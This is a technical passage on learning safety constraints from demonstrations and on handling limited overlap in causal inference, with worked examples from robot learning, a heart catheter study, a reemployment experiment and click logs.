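At x = 2, the demonstrator plays u = −1, arrives at 1 and earns −2. If the robot instead does nothing (u = 0), under the true model it stays at 2 and earns −4, which is worse. The second model predicts that it drifts to 1 and earns −1, and the third that it reaches 0.5 and earns −0.25. Under either of these two models, doing nothing earns more than the demonstrator's action, so the learner labels it a violation, although no constraint forbids it. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because the demonstrator takes every other action at x = 2 with probability zero. Positivity fails here as it does at the mouth of Mill Lane, but here the failure affects the dynamics as well as the constraint.

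The problem is smaller when demonstrators vary their actions, and it would also be smaller if the noise kept altered actions close to the demonstrated ones. But in the robot tests, the noise had a standard deviation of 2, while motor commands could range only from −1 to 1. The method set any command beyond those limits to the nearest limit, so at least 61 per cent of the altered commands were at full power in either direction. The generated trajectories start from demonstrated states, but their actions can differ from the demonstrated ones as early as the first step.

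Zhang and colleagues checked the generated trajectories against the true constraints, which the learner never saw. Between 92 and 100 per cent of the trajectories labelled as violations contained at least one forbidden state, and 75 to 100 per cent of the states in them were forbidden. This is good evidence that the labels were usually right about the states the model produced. It doesn't show that a real robot would reach those states, because the check used the model's own predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that a command makes the robot exceed its speed limit, the predicted state still counts as a correct detection.

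A test on recorded transitions gave more mixed results. Its score is the probability that the learned constraint rates a random forbidden transition as more dangerous than a random permitted one, so guessing scores 0.5. CF-KKT scored 0.99 for the running robot, 0.83 and 0.71 for the two robots with speed limits, 0.62 for the robot with limited joint speeds and 0.60 for the hopping robot. For the robot with limited joint speeds, every generated state labelled as forbidden was forbidden, yet the network did little better than chance on recorded transitions. The learned constraints accepted fewer transitions than the true ones on all five tasks, which may partly explain CF-KKT's low number of violations.

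Longer trajectories increase the reliance on the model, because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction, but some constraints need them. For the running robot, none of the selected trajectories broke the position limit on the first step, but 83 per cent were in violation by the twenty-fourth. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the trajectory length to 48 steps, the average number of violations by the final policy rose on all five tasks, including from 54 to 80 for the running robot. Results varied too much between seeds to attribute the increase to model error with any confidence.

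Their formal analysis of wrong dynamics covers only the version in which the form of the constraint is known. Let ψ̂ be the fitted weights of the dynamics network and θ(ψ) the constraint parameter that the method would recover with weights ψ. If the optimality conditions determine the solution cleanly at ψ̂, then for all ψ close enough to ψ̂,

|θ(ψ) − θ(ψ̂)| ≤ K × (distance from ψ to ψ̂) + a remainder of the order of that distance squared.

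With K = 5, for example, weights that are off by 0.01 shift the recovered limit by at most about 0.05. K can be very large when the conditions barely determine the solution. Using the bound also requires knowing how far the fitted weights are from the correct ones, even when the fit is perfect. The three models above all fit the log perfectly, but their weights on x and u are (1, 1), (0.5, 0) and (0.25, −0.5), and we can't tell from the log which pair is correct. The analysis is therefore reassuring about small errors, but missing actions can cause large ones.

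How often the running robot violates its constraints can depend heavily on the reward's slopes. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the known reward with a network trained to predict its values, violations rose from 54 to 134 per episode. When they also trained the network to match the reward's slopes, violations fell to 51. The dynamics network is trained on values alone, and it can't be corrected in a similar way because nobody knows the true slopes of the dynamics. *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) reports that differences between the training and deployment environments can also make inferred constraints unreliable and lead to unsafe movements.

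### Lowering the value of unfamiliar states

SafeQIL, from *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, makes unfamiliar states less attractive without determining which of them are forbidden. In those states, it largely replaces the task reward with the penalty log φ(s), where φ(s) is the estimated probability that state s is among the demonstrated ones. The penalty is about −0.1 when φ is 0.9 and −4.6 when φ is 0.01. For each unfamiliar state, the algorithm also finds a similar demonstrated state and discourages any value for the unfamiliar state above its estimate for the demonstrated one. As a result, a shortcut through unfamiliar states can't look much better than a similar demonstrated route, however high the task reward.

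The method needs no dynamics model because the policy practises in the environment itself. This means the policy enters unsafe states during training, which is harmless in a simulator. The tests used 40 human demonstrations per task, recorded by keyboard, none of which incurred any safety cost. VICRL, one of the methods compared, infers a probability distribution over possible constraints.

| Task | Cost, SafeQIL | Cost, VICRL | Cost, no constraint | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, VICRL | Reward, human |
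|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 34.2 | 63.0 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 21.9 | 11.4 |
| Circle within a boundary | 29.3 | 5.5 | 392.2 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 70.1 | 34.7 | 299.3 | −3.8 | −14.1 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 57.2 | 55.8 | 245.4 | −0.6 | −9.1 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL always had a lower cost than the unconstrained policy and the method of Anwar and colleagues. VICRL had a lower cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, but it performed very badly on the button-pressing and pushing tasks. On those two tasks, the human demonstrators earned clearly positive rewards with zero cost, while SafeQIL earned negative rewards and still violated the constraints. Staying near the demonstrations doesn't guarantee safety when the policy can't reproduce them.

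SafeQIL also doesn't produce a constraint that an engineer could reuse on another robot. Its values combine safety with the reward for one task, and a low value may mean that a state is dangerous, unfamiliar or far from the goal.

### Labels from the states a learner reaches

The more direct remedy is to collect data where it is missing. DAgger does this by having the demonstrator label the states that the partly trained policy reaches. Ross and colleagues tried it on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a track floating in space. When the policy trained only on laps driven by a person, more laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart stopped falling after 15 rounds. The earlier falls did no harm, since the game puts the kart back in the middle of the track.

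In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) trained a 420-gram quadcopter to fly among trees using one camera. Their pilot avoided trees early, so the demonstrations were mostly straight flight with trees off to the side. The first learned controller made mistakes that brought the drone closer to trees than the pilot had ever flown it, and the data contained no turns sharp enough to avoid them. In later rounds, the drone flew itself while the pilot moved a joystick to show what it should have done.

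Even these labels were hard to get right. The joystick didn't steer the drone, so the pilot couldn't feel the effect of a command and tended to turn too far. The researchers added a line on the camera image to show the commanded direction, and let the pilot label recordings at a third of their original speed. After three rounds indoors, the drone avoided every obstacle in the 11 arrangements it had trained on. Outdoors, on a light tether, it flew an average of about 50 metres between failures in a park and 40 metres in dense forest, where the pilot managed about 80. That is 20 to 25 failures per kilometre for the drone, which is acceptable for a cheap drone on a tether but not for a car carrying passengers. Many failures involved branches too thin to see or trees outside the camera's view, which better labels alone couldn't fix.

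To limit the damage, the pilot could take over or force a landing before a crash. The training data therefore came only from a region the paper calls "safe", and DAgger's guarantee holds only if some learnable policy can stay inside that region. A takeover is useful for learning a constraint because it shows that the pilot expected danger, but it also ends the recording.

The car with strong brakes needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s. It travels another 10 metres if the supervisor takes half a second to react, so the supervisor has to decide to intervene at least 35 metres from the tree. If the supervisor always does this in time and then brakes fully, the log contains no states at that speed within 25 metres of the tree. A supervisor who wants an extra 20 metres of margin widens this gap to 45 metres, even though the car could still stop safely from the farthest 20. More rounds of DAgger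 won't fill the gap unless the supervisor intervenes later.

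## Trimming patients without comparable cases in a heart catheter study

Medical researchers often can't fill gaps like the one the cautious supervisor leaves, because they can't ask doctors to treat unsuitable patients just to collect data. Instead, they can trim the data by leaving out patients who have no comparable cases, and draw conclusions only about the rest. Statisticians have tried many versions of this method on the same hospital records, from a study of right heart catheterisation.

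The heart catheter in this study is a thin tube that a doctor passes into the right side of the heart to measure how well it is working. The measurements can guide treatment, but the procedure can cause serious complications. The records cover 5,735 critically ill adults at five American medical centres, of whom 2,184 received a catheter within 24 hours of admission. According to *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap via Polynomial Approximation* (2026), 38.0 per cent of these 2,184 patients died within 30 days, compared with 30.6 per cent of the other 3,551. The catheter might have caused this difference of 7.4 percentage points, but doctors also tended to use it on sicker patients.

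To separate the two explanations, researchers compare treated and untreated patients who were alike on admission. The records describe each patient by 72 characteristics, too many to find exact matches, so the researchers combine them into a propensity score, the estimated probability that the patient receives a catheter. All the estimates below assume that the 72 characteristics include everything that affected both the doctor's choice and the patient's survival. If they do, treated and untreated patients with the same score are comparable on average.

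Most treated patients have scores above 0.5 and most untreated patients have scores below it, as Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky note in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (2016). The difficult cases are patients with scores near 0 or 1. *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?* (2025) reports that 16.3 per cent of the patients score below 0.1 and 1.8 per cent score above 0.9. That is about 935 patients who were unlikely to get a catheter and 103 who were very likely to. If the scores are accurate, fewer than about 94 of the 935 received one.

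### Why one patient can count as a hundred

Inverse weighting corrects for the doctors' choices by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them. A treated patient with score e gets the weight 1/e, and an untreated patient gets 1/(1 − e). With a score of 0.01, a treated patient has a weight of 100 and an untreated patient has a weight of 1.01. The treated patient's weight is so large because only one in a hundred such patients receives a catheter, and that one represents them all.

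These weights give the right answer on average, but a few patients can dominate the result. Among 1,000 patients with a score of 0.01, about ten receive a catheter, so one more death among those ten raises the estimated death rate with a catheter by ten percentage points. Among 1,000 patients with a score of 0.5, one more death raises it by only 0.2 points. In general, if individual outcomes have variance σ², the estimated effect in a group of n patients with score e has the variance

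σ² / (n e (1 − e)).

This variance is 4σ²/n at a score of 0.5 and about 101σ²/n at 0.01, so the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about five times as large at 0.01.

When Li and colleagues compared health spending between White and Asian Americans, one Asian woman received almost a third of the total weight of all 1,446 Asians. Her body mass index was 55.4, a value far more common among the White people in the survey. The weighting was supposed to make the two groups more alike, but it made them less alike.

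The same thing can happen even if positivity holds, meaning that every patient has some chance of either treatment. For example, if the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance of the inverse-weighted estimate is infinite. For a usable estimate, the scores also have to stay far enough from 0 and 1.

### Choosing whom to leave out

Analysts had long dropped patients with extreme scores, but chose the cut-offs by judgement. In *Dealing with Limited Overlap in Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2009), Crump, Hotz and colleagues looked for the group of patients for which they could estimate the average effect most precisely. Their earlier draft, *Moving the Goalposts* (2006), explains the reasoning.

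Let k = 1/(e(1 − e)), which is 4 for a score of 0.5 and grows towards either end of the scale. Suppose an analyst keeps a share p of the N patients, and the average of k among them is m. If outcomes are equally variable for all kinds of patients, the variance of the estimated effect is about

(σ²/N) × m/p.

Leaving out patients with a high k lowers m, but it also lowers p. To find the best compromise, write m/p as pm/p² and add a tiny share d of patients with some value k. The top of the fraction grows by the proportion kd/(pm) and the bottom by about 2d/p. The variance therefore falls if k is less than 2m and rises if k is more than 2m. The best rule is to keep a patient only if k is at most twice the average among the patients kept. Since k depends only on the score, this gives two symmetrical cut-offs, α and 1 − α, with

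1/(α(1 − α)) = 2 × (average of 1/(e(1 − e)) among patients with scores from α to 1 − α).

If no patient's k is more than twice the average for the whole sample, the analyst should keep everyone.

Suppose 900 patients have a score of 0.5 and 100 have a score of 0.01. Dropping the 100 cuts the variance by about two-thirds, even though it shrinks the sample by a tenth. If the 100 had a score of 0.2 instead, their k would be only 6.25, and dropping them would raise the variance by about 5 per cent.

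With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the equation gives a cut-off of about 0.10. Crump and colleagues recommend cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9 as a rule of thumb for other distributions too. Across the distributions they tried, the variance under this rule was never more than 4 per cent above the minimum, and trimming could reduce the variance by a factor of up to ten.

The calculation doesn't use outcomes, so an analyst can't choose the cut-off to get a preferred answer. It assumes that outcomes are equally variable, which is not quite true of deaths. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is 0.16 at a risk of 20 per cent and 0.25 at 50 per cent. But this difference is small compared with the difference between a k of 4 and a k of 101.

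### The catheter estimates

The rule of thumb dropped 1,007 of the 5,735 patients in the catheter study, or 17.6 per cent, leaving 4,728. The table shows the estimated increase in 30-day mortality that Li and colleagues report for several methods.

| Method | Increase in deaths (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 7.36 | 1.27 |
| Inverse weights, all patients | 5.93 | 2.46 |
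| Inverse weights, scores from 0.1 to 0.9 | 5.90 | 1.43 |
| 1,563 matched pairs | 6.78 | 1.56 |
| Overlap weights | 6.54 | 1.32 |

Trimming hardly changed the estimate but made it much more precise. The table probably overstates the gain in precision, because the trimmed result comes from Crump and colleagues and the untrimmed one from Li and colleagues' own calculation. *A Simple Adjustment for Bandwidth Snooping* (2014) uses one procedure for both results. Its 95 per cent interval is 2.7 to 9.2 points without trimming and 3.1 to 8.7 with it, which implies standard errors of about 1.7 and 1.4. Trimming therefore lowered the standard error by about 14 per cent, although dropping 1,007 patients at random would have raised it by about 10 per cent.

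Analysts who try several cut-offs and report the one they like best make their result look more certain than it is. *A Simple Adjustment* corrects for this by widening the intervals to hold for every cut-off from 0 to 0.1 at once. The trimmed interval becomes 2.4 to 9.4 points, which still excludes zero, so the finding of harm does not depend on the choice of cut-off.

In other data sets, the estimate is more sensitive to the cut-off. When Li and colleagues compared health spending between White and Hispanic Americans, the estimated gap was $699 without trimming, $611 with a cut-off of 0.01, $1,326 with 0.05 and $1,171 with 0.1. An analyst who had tried only one of these cut-offs would not have known how much the estimate depended on it.

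### A different group of patients

The trimmed estimate is more precise, but it applies only to patients with scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Most of the excluded patients are of a kind that doctors rarely catheterised, so the estimate doesn't help a hospital decide whether to extend the procedure to them. *How Much Weak Overlap* calculates an implied effect of 7.4 points for the excluded patients, with a standard error of 6.4. The catheter might therefore do anything from lowering their death rate by 5 points to raising it by 20.

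Crump and colleagues acknowledge this loss. They call the group left after trimming a convenient statistical summary, find it hard to argue that the group is of interest in its own right, and recommend reporting its result alongside the estimate for everyone. They suggest using the result, for example, to find out whether a drug harms at least some patients, because a precise answer about part of the population can be enough for that.

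Traskin and Small (2012), in *Defining the Study Population for an Observational Study to Ensure Sufficient Overlap*, are more positive about the patients who remain. These patients' treatment depends on where they live, what they prefer or which doctor they see, so new evidence could change it. If doctors then change their practice, the right treatment for a different group will be in doubt, and the next study can cover that group. Each study can thus extend reliable answers to more patients, much as each round of DAgger extends a robot's data.

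Trimming can remove most of a sample. In a draft, Crump and colleagues apply it to a job-training programme with 185 trainees and a comparison group of 2,490 people from a general household survey. The year before the programme, the trainees earned $1,530 on average and the comparison group $19,060. The best cut-off was 0.066, which kept only 312 of the 2,675 people. By their calculation, this lowered the variance by a factor of 160,000, which mainly shows that any estimate of the effect of job training on the whole sample would be too imprecise to be useful. The estimates for different groups differed in sign, but none was precise enough for this to mean much.

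### Giving less weight instead of none

A cut-off at 0.1 drops a patient who scores 0.099 and keeps a nearly identical one who scores 0.101. Li and colleagues avoid this with overlap weights, which are 1 − e for each treated patient and e for each untreated patient, so each patient's weight is their probability of having received the other treatment. A treated patient with a score of 0.01 now gets a weight of 0.99 instead of 100, and the 99 or so untreated patients with the same score get 0.01 each.

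As a result, patients with score e count in proportion to e(1 − e). A patient with a score of 0.1 counts 36 per cent as much as one with a score of 0.5, and a patient with a score of 0.01 counts 4 per cent as much. If outcomes are equally variable, these weights give the lowest variance of any that balance the two groups. When the scores come from a logistic regression, the weighted groups have exactly the same average on every characteristic in the regression.

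In the catheter study, overlap weights gave the lowest standard error of any adjusted estimate. The estimated increase in deaths was about a tenth higher than with trimming. The difference may be due to chance, or the catheter may do slightly more harm to the patients doctors were most divided about. As with trimming, the estimate is not an average over everyone in the study. The group it describes is also harder to picture, because most of its members are only partly counted.

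Overlap weights have the greatest advantage over a fixed cut-off when one group is much larger than the other. For two overlapping groups, one 20 times the size of the other, Li and colleagues calculated each method's variance relative to that of a simple comparison of averages. The relative variance was 2.48 with inverse weights, 3.31 after trimming at 0.1 and 0.9, and 1.06 with overlap weights. Trimming increased the variance because almost everyone had a low score, including people with plenty of counterparts in the larger group.

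### Finding and describing the gaps

Researchers usually look for gaps by plotting a histogram of the scores, as Ma et al. note in *Testing limited overlap*. If treated and untreated patients are plotted separately, a gap is a range of scores where only one group has bars. The histograms depend on the model used to calculate the scores. A crude model can hide a gap by giving everyone a score near the middle, while a very flexible one can push the scores towards 0 and 1 until it separates the groups completely. Li and colleagues recommend sorting patients into ten bands by score and checking that the predicted share of treated patients in each band matches the actual share.

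In 2012, Petersen and colleagues proposed a form of bootstrap to measure how much the gaps distort an estimate, which a histogram does not show. The analyst fits one model of who gets the treatment and another of the outcomes, then uses them to generate many artificial data sets with a known true effect. If an estimator's average result differs from that effect, the gaps are a likely reason.

Li and colleagues ran a similar simulation on the catheter data. They kept the real patients' characteristics and treatments, replaced the outcomes with artificial ones from a linear model, and repeated this 1,000 times. After trimming, the average error in the estimated effect was 1.10 percentage points with inverse weighting and 1.44 with matching. Matching followed by overlap weights had a smaller error of 0.81. The simulated effect was the same for every patient, so trimming could not have caused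 these errors by changing the group. For the same reason, the simulation couldn't show how much the effect in the trimmed group might differ from the effect in all patients.

*Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* reviewed 79 studies, of which 54 did not mention positivity and only 20 reported looking for violations of it. Studies that used reinforcement learning tended to mention such assumptions less often than studies that used established statistical methods for treatments over time.

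Even with a well-chosen cut-off, a doctor can't tell whether "patients with scores between 0.1 and 0.9" includes a particular patient. Traskin and Small therefore approximate the trimmed group with a decision tree. They label each patient as too low, included or too high, and fit a small tree that predicts the label from a few familiar characteristics. They choose the tree's size by comparing the variance of the effect in the tree's group with the variance in the best group. A ratio of 1.5, for example, means that using the simpler description raises the variance by 50 per cent.

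A simple description can also cover combinations of characteristics that no patient has. MaxBox, a method from *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014), describes the group by a range for each characteristic, and these ranges together form a box. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) tested MaxBox on a small standard data set and found that the box included a large area outside the true overlap. The paper's own method, OverRule, also learns readable rules but takes account of where there are any data. For the bread van, a box might be the smallest rectangle on the map that contains all twenty trips. A fleet manager could easily understand this rectangle, but it might well include Mill Lane.

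### More characteristics, less overlap

Researchers usually try to record as many characteristics as possible, so that hidden differences between the groups don't distort the comparison. But each additional characteristic also makes the treatment easier to predict, which pushes the scores towards 0 and 1. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) study this conflict in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*. They prove that strict overlap, the condition that every score lies between some fixed η and 1 − η, with η above zero, limits how much the treated and untreated groups can differ in their average characteristics. The limit tightens as the number of characteristics grows. With many characteristics, the average difference has to be close to zero, as the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains.

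Suppose, for example, that half of all patients receive a treatment, and that each of several unrelated traits predicts it only weakly, occurring in 55 per cent of treated and 45 per cent of untreated patients. Each trait a patient has multiplies the odds of treatment by 55/45, or about 1.22, and each missing trait divides them by the same number. With ten traits, every patient's score, or probability of treatment, lies between 0.1 and 0.9. With eleven, a patient with all of them scores just over 0.9. With 72, about a third of patients fall outside that range, and with 1,000, almost everyone does.

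The real catheter data are less extreme than this example, with about 18 per cent of patients outside the range. One reason may be that many of the 72 characteristics are related, so each adds little new information.

An analyst can restore overlap by dropping characteristics, but this may bring back the bias that adjusting for them was meant to remove. If the catheter study ignored how ill people were on admission, the histograms would overlap more, but the estimated effect of the catheter would include some of the deaths that the illness caused. An analyst can safely drop a characteristic that affects the choice of treatment but has no other connection with survival, such as which of two equally good doctors was on duty. Identifying such a characteristic requires medical knowledge, because the lack of overlap makes it hard to check from the data whether the characteristic is connected with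 survival in other ways.

### A declared region for a monitor

All of these methods compare two groups, which don't have to differ in treatment. Li and colleagues' spending study, for example, compares groups by race. For a safety monitor, one group is the demonstrator's log and the other is a record of what the deployed policy does. Engineers can train a classifier to tell the two apart and use its output e(s, a), the estimated probability that a state and action come from the log, as the propensity score. The demonstrator's policy π(a | s) can serve as the propensity score only in states the demonstrator visited, while the classifier also returns a score in other states.

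Trimming then means setting a lower limit on e, below which the monitor gives no verdict. No upper limit is needed, because situations that occur in the log but not in deployment do no harm. Crump and colleagues derive a similar one-sided rule for estimating a treatment's effect only on the people who received it. MT-ICL uses almost the same classifier to forbid whatever only the learner does, whereas a trimmed monitor gives no verdict in those cases.

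Engineers can't simply adopt the limit of 0.1. Suppose the log holds 20,000 moments of driving and the deployment record 400,000. A situation that is equally common in both then scores 1/21, or about 0.05, and falls below the limit although the log covers it well. If the classifier gives both records equal total weight, the same situation scores 0.5, and a score of 0.1 means that a situation is nine times as common in deployment as in the log. Even then, a situation that scores 0.1 and makes up one in 1,000 moments of deployment would appear only about twice in the log, perhaps both times in the same second of the same trip. So the engineers would also need to require that a situation appear in a minimum number of separate trips in the log.

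If the demonstrator broke no rules, every alarm the monitor raises on the log is false, so engineers can also use inverse weights here to estimate the rate of false alarms on permitted behaviour in deployment. With the two groups weighted equally, each moment in the log gets the weight (1 − e)/e, where e is its score. A moment with a score of 0.01 then counts 99 times, so the estimate can be as unstable as the one in the catheter study. Trimming or overlap weights would make it more stable, but it would then describe different situations. Engineers can't estimate how many violations the monitor misses with any weighting, because the log contains none.

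The conflict that D'Amour and colleagues describe is severe when a monitor uses camera images, which contain thousands of details. If the log dates from June and deployment begins in December, the classifier can distinguish the two by the bare trees alone. Every deployment score is then close to zero, and the monitor has no region left in which it can give a result. Engineers can recover a large region by removing the season from the classifier's inputs, but if they also remove signs of ice, the monitor will classify a frozen road as familiar.

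Trimming has a further consequence for constraints that it does not have in medicine. A classifier that looks only at states would keep the junction at Mill Lane inside the region, so the monitor would judge a turn for which it has no data. A classifier that also looks at actions would exclude the turn, along with every other action the driver avoided. Trimming on both therefore removes every forbidden action, and the remaining data can only support classifying an action as permitted. To classify an action as forbidden, the monitor needs either labelled violations or an argument from outside the region, such as the fact that the lane would have saved five minutes.

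## Bounding the effect that trimming leaves out in a reemployment experiment

Analysts can sometimes report a range of possible effects for the cases they trim. Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, tried this on data from a randomised experiment. They removed part of the data themselves, so they could compare both the trimmed estimate and the range with the result from the full data.

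The Pennsylvania Reemployment Bonus Demonstration tested financial incentives for finding work in 1988 and 1989. It randomly assigned about 15,000 people claiming unemployment insurance to one of six treatment groups or a control group. Ma and colleagues took a random sample of 539 claimants from groups 4 and 6, with 60 recorded characteristics per person. The outcome is the logarithm of the time a person stayed unemployed. The difference between the two groups is −0.2, or about 18 per cent less time out of work. This figure is an estimate from only 539 people, but Ma and colleagues treat it as the true effect because people were assigned to the groups at random.

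Random assignment gives everyone a propensity score near 0.5. To create gaps, the researchers trained a model to predict how strongly the treatment affects each claimant, ranked the claimants by this prediction, and gave those at both ends a small chance of treatment. In the standard setting, the 8.5 per cent at each end got scores between 0.005 and 0.03, another 10 per cent got scores between 0.03 and 0.1, and everyone else got 0.5. The researchers then drew a new treatment for each claimant with the assigned probability, and kept the record only if the draw matched the real treatment. A treated claimant with a score of 0.02 therefore stayed in the data about one time in fifty. On average, about 48 per cent of the records remain, or some 260.

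An analyst who sees only these records would normally trim them. In the test, the analyst tried cut-offs from 0.01 to 0.07 and reported the one that gave the shortest confidence interval. As the researchers enlarged the group with extreme scores, this interval contained the true effect in substantially fewer of 100 runs.

A simulation in the same paper spreads 500 cases along a line from 0 to 1, with little overlap in the middle fifth or in the outer tenth at each end. If new data fill the gaps at the ends but not the middle, the trimmed interval contains the true effect in 90 per cent of 200 runs. If the new data fill the middle but not the ends, the interval contains it in 5 per cent. The remaining gap covers a fifth of the line in both cases, so the share of cases trimmed is a poor guide to the size of the error.

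The reason is that the effect for everyone has two parts:

full effect = (share kept × effect among those kept) + (share left out × effect among those left out).

Suppose the effect is −0.15 for the 80 per cent of claimants who remain after trimming and −0.40 for the other 20 per cent. The first group contributes −0.12 to the overall effect and the second −0.08, for a total of −0.20. The trimmed interval in this test estimates only the first contribution, which amounts to assuming that the second is zero. A reader who takes the trimmed result as the effect of the programme makes the same assumption. The interval can miss the overall effect and still be right about the claimants it covers. The test is also a hard one, because the claimants who lost their overlap were those with the most unusual predicted effects.

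### Using only the range of the outcome

The most cautious way to fill in the second part uses only the smallest and largest values the outcome can take. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. If death counts as 1 and survival as 0, a group's death rate under a treatment it never received lies between 0 and 1. The analyst calculates the effect once with 0 and once with 1, and reports both results.

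*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) applies this worst case only to the people without overlap. If a patient was very unlikely to get a catheter, many similar patients went without one, so only the outcome with a catheter is unknown. For an outcome between 0 and 1, the gap between the upper and lower bounds then equals the share of people whose scores are too close to 0 or 1.

In the heart catheter study, about 18 per cent of patients had such scores, with cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9, so the bounds are about 18 percentage points apart. Where they lie depends on the death rates observed in these groups. If those rates matched the study-wide averages, 30.6 per cent without a catheter and 38.0 per cent with one, the increase in the death rate across all patients would lie between −1.3 and 16.8 points, before allowing for chance. Unlike the interval around the trimmed estimate, these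 bounds include zero.

We can also work backwards to find what effect the catheter would need to have on the excluded patients for the overall effect to be zero. Huang (2024) proposes a sensitivity analysis based on the share of people left out and how much leaving them out changes the effect. With 18 per cent left out and an effect of 5.9 points among the rest, the catheter would have to lower the death rate of the excluded patients by about 27 points. If about 31 per cent of them die without it, it would have to prevent nearly all of those deaths. The Manski bounds include zero only because they allow for an effect this large. A doctor could reasonably rule it out, but the conclusion would then depend on the doctor's knowledge.

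*Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations* (2021) points out that Manski's bounds need an outcome with a known, limited range and can be loose when lack of overlap is the only problem. The logarithm of unemployment time has no natural upper limit, so an analyst of the Pennsylvania data would have to choose one, and the bounds would depend on that choice.

A safety monitor can use these bounds to limit a whole policy's violation rate, but not to judge the risk in a single unfamiliar state. Suppose a delivery van spends 3 per cent of its time in situations that the log doesn't cover, and breaks a rule 0.1 per cent of the time in the situations that the log does cover. Its overall violation rate is then between about 0.1 per cent, if it never breaks a rule in the unfamiliar situations, and 3.1 per cent, if it always does. In any one unfamiliar situation,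 the bounds on the risk are still 0 and 100 per cent.

### Limiting how fast the outcome can change

To say more about a single situation, the analyst has to assume that similar situations have similar outcomes. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, do this with a Lipschitz constant, the limit on change per unit of distance that King and Zeng used to compare two models. If μ(x) is the average outcome of an action in situation x, and d(x, x′) is the distance between two situations, the assumption is

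|μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′).

Let m(x_j) be the estimated average outcome at a situation x_j that the data cover, and let the outcome lie between ℓ and u. For a situation x in the gap, the bounds are

lower bound = the larger of ℓ and the highest value of m(x_j) − L × d(x, x_j),

upper bound = the smaller of u and the lowest value of m(x_j) + L × d(x, x_j),

where j runs over all the covered situations. Suppose L is 0.1 and x lies between two covered points, one at a distance of 1 with an average outcome of 0.3, the other at a distance of 3 with an average of 0.6. The nearer point implies that the outcome at x is between 0.2 and 0.4. The farther point implies that it is between 0.3 and 0.9. Together they leave 0.3 to 0.4, so here a distant observation halves the range.

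Other uncovered points can't narrow the range further. A bound on x derived through a second uncovered point depends on the sum of two distances, which is never shorter than the direct distance from x to the covered point. A program therefore needs only the distances from uncovered to covered points and doesn't have to solve a large optimisation problem. Khan and colleagues prove that even unlimited data from the same process would not give tighter bounds than these under the assumption.

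Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, use a simpler version for policies that change everyone's exposure, such as cutting each person's contact with pesticides by 20 per cent. They compare each uncovered value with one covered value. The range extends L times the distance between the two values on either side of the outcome at the covered one, so the nearest covered value gives the narrowest range. In the example above, this would give 0.2 to 0.4. They accept the wider range because its width is easy to interpret and because they can calculate confidence intervals for its ends after moving the comparison points slightly inward from the edge of the data.

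Khan and colleagues tested their bounds on visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009. Yahoo had chosen the featured article at random, so the full data show what any rule for choosing articles would have achieved. The researchers then cut the log to 10,086 visits to mimic a more selective site. In this reduced log, visitors who scored at most 0.5 on one characteristic, and so seemed unlikely to click, saw only the more promising half of the articles. The task was to estimate the click rate if the site lowered this threshold and showed some of these visitors any article, even though the reduced log has no record of such visitors seeing the weaker articles.

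| New threshold | Visits affected by the gap | Reduction in width compared with Manski bounds, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% |

A logistic regression fitted to the log overestimated the click rate, and its error grew as the threshold moved further from 0.5. The bounds also widened. For the larger values of L, they consistently overlapped the confidence interval from the fully random data. The regression alone would have given a single estimate at each threshold, with no sign that some estimates were less accurate than others.

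### How irregular the outcome would have to be

The width of the bounds depends on L, whose true value is unknown. Khan and colleagues therefore advise against choosing one value in advance. They recommend first deciding what the policy has to achieve, then finding the largest L for which the bounds still guarantee it. If the site's manager wanted a click rate of at least 4.5 per cent with a threshold of 0.30, the guarantee would hold as long as L was at most 0.5. At that value, two visitors who differ by 0.1 on one characteristic may differ by up to five percentage points in their chance of clicking. That is a large difference relative to a required click rate of 4.5 per cent, so the manager might well accept the conclusion.

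Ma and colleagues use the same idea to test trimmed results. They estimate the first part of the effect in the usual way and apply the Lipschitz assumption only to the second part, which comes from the people who were trimmed. They fill in each trimmed person's missing outcome with a weighted average of outcomes from similar people who received the other treatment. Averaging over more people reduces the effect of chance, but it includes people who are less similar, which increases the largest possible bias. They choose the balance that gives the shortest interval with guaranteed coverage for every outcome function within the limit L. An earlier approach by Armstrong and Kolesár applied this worst case to the whole sample and produced much wider intervals, because it made little use of the good data on people who were not trimmed.

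To judge whether a value of L is plausible, the researchers look at how quickly outcomes change where there is overlap. Using a fitted model of the outcome, they calculate the slope between every pair of covered claimants. They take a high percentile of the slopes for each claimant, then keep the largest of these values. In the Pennsylvania data, the 95th percentile gives L = 0.32. With that value, expected unemployment time can differ by a factor of at most about 1.38 between two claimants one unit apart.

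With this limit, the 95 per cent interval for the omitted part of the effect contained the true value in all 100 runs at every level of overlap tested. The method is therefore cautious, and its intervals were wider than the trimmed ones. To get an interval for the full effect, the researchers added the lower ends of the two intervals together and did the same with the upper ends, after widening each interval to 97.5 per cent confidence so that the sum still had 95. This combined interval was also reliable in the tests, and was considerably narrower than the whole-sample interval.

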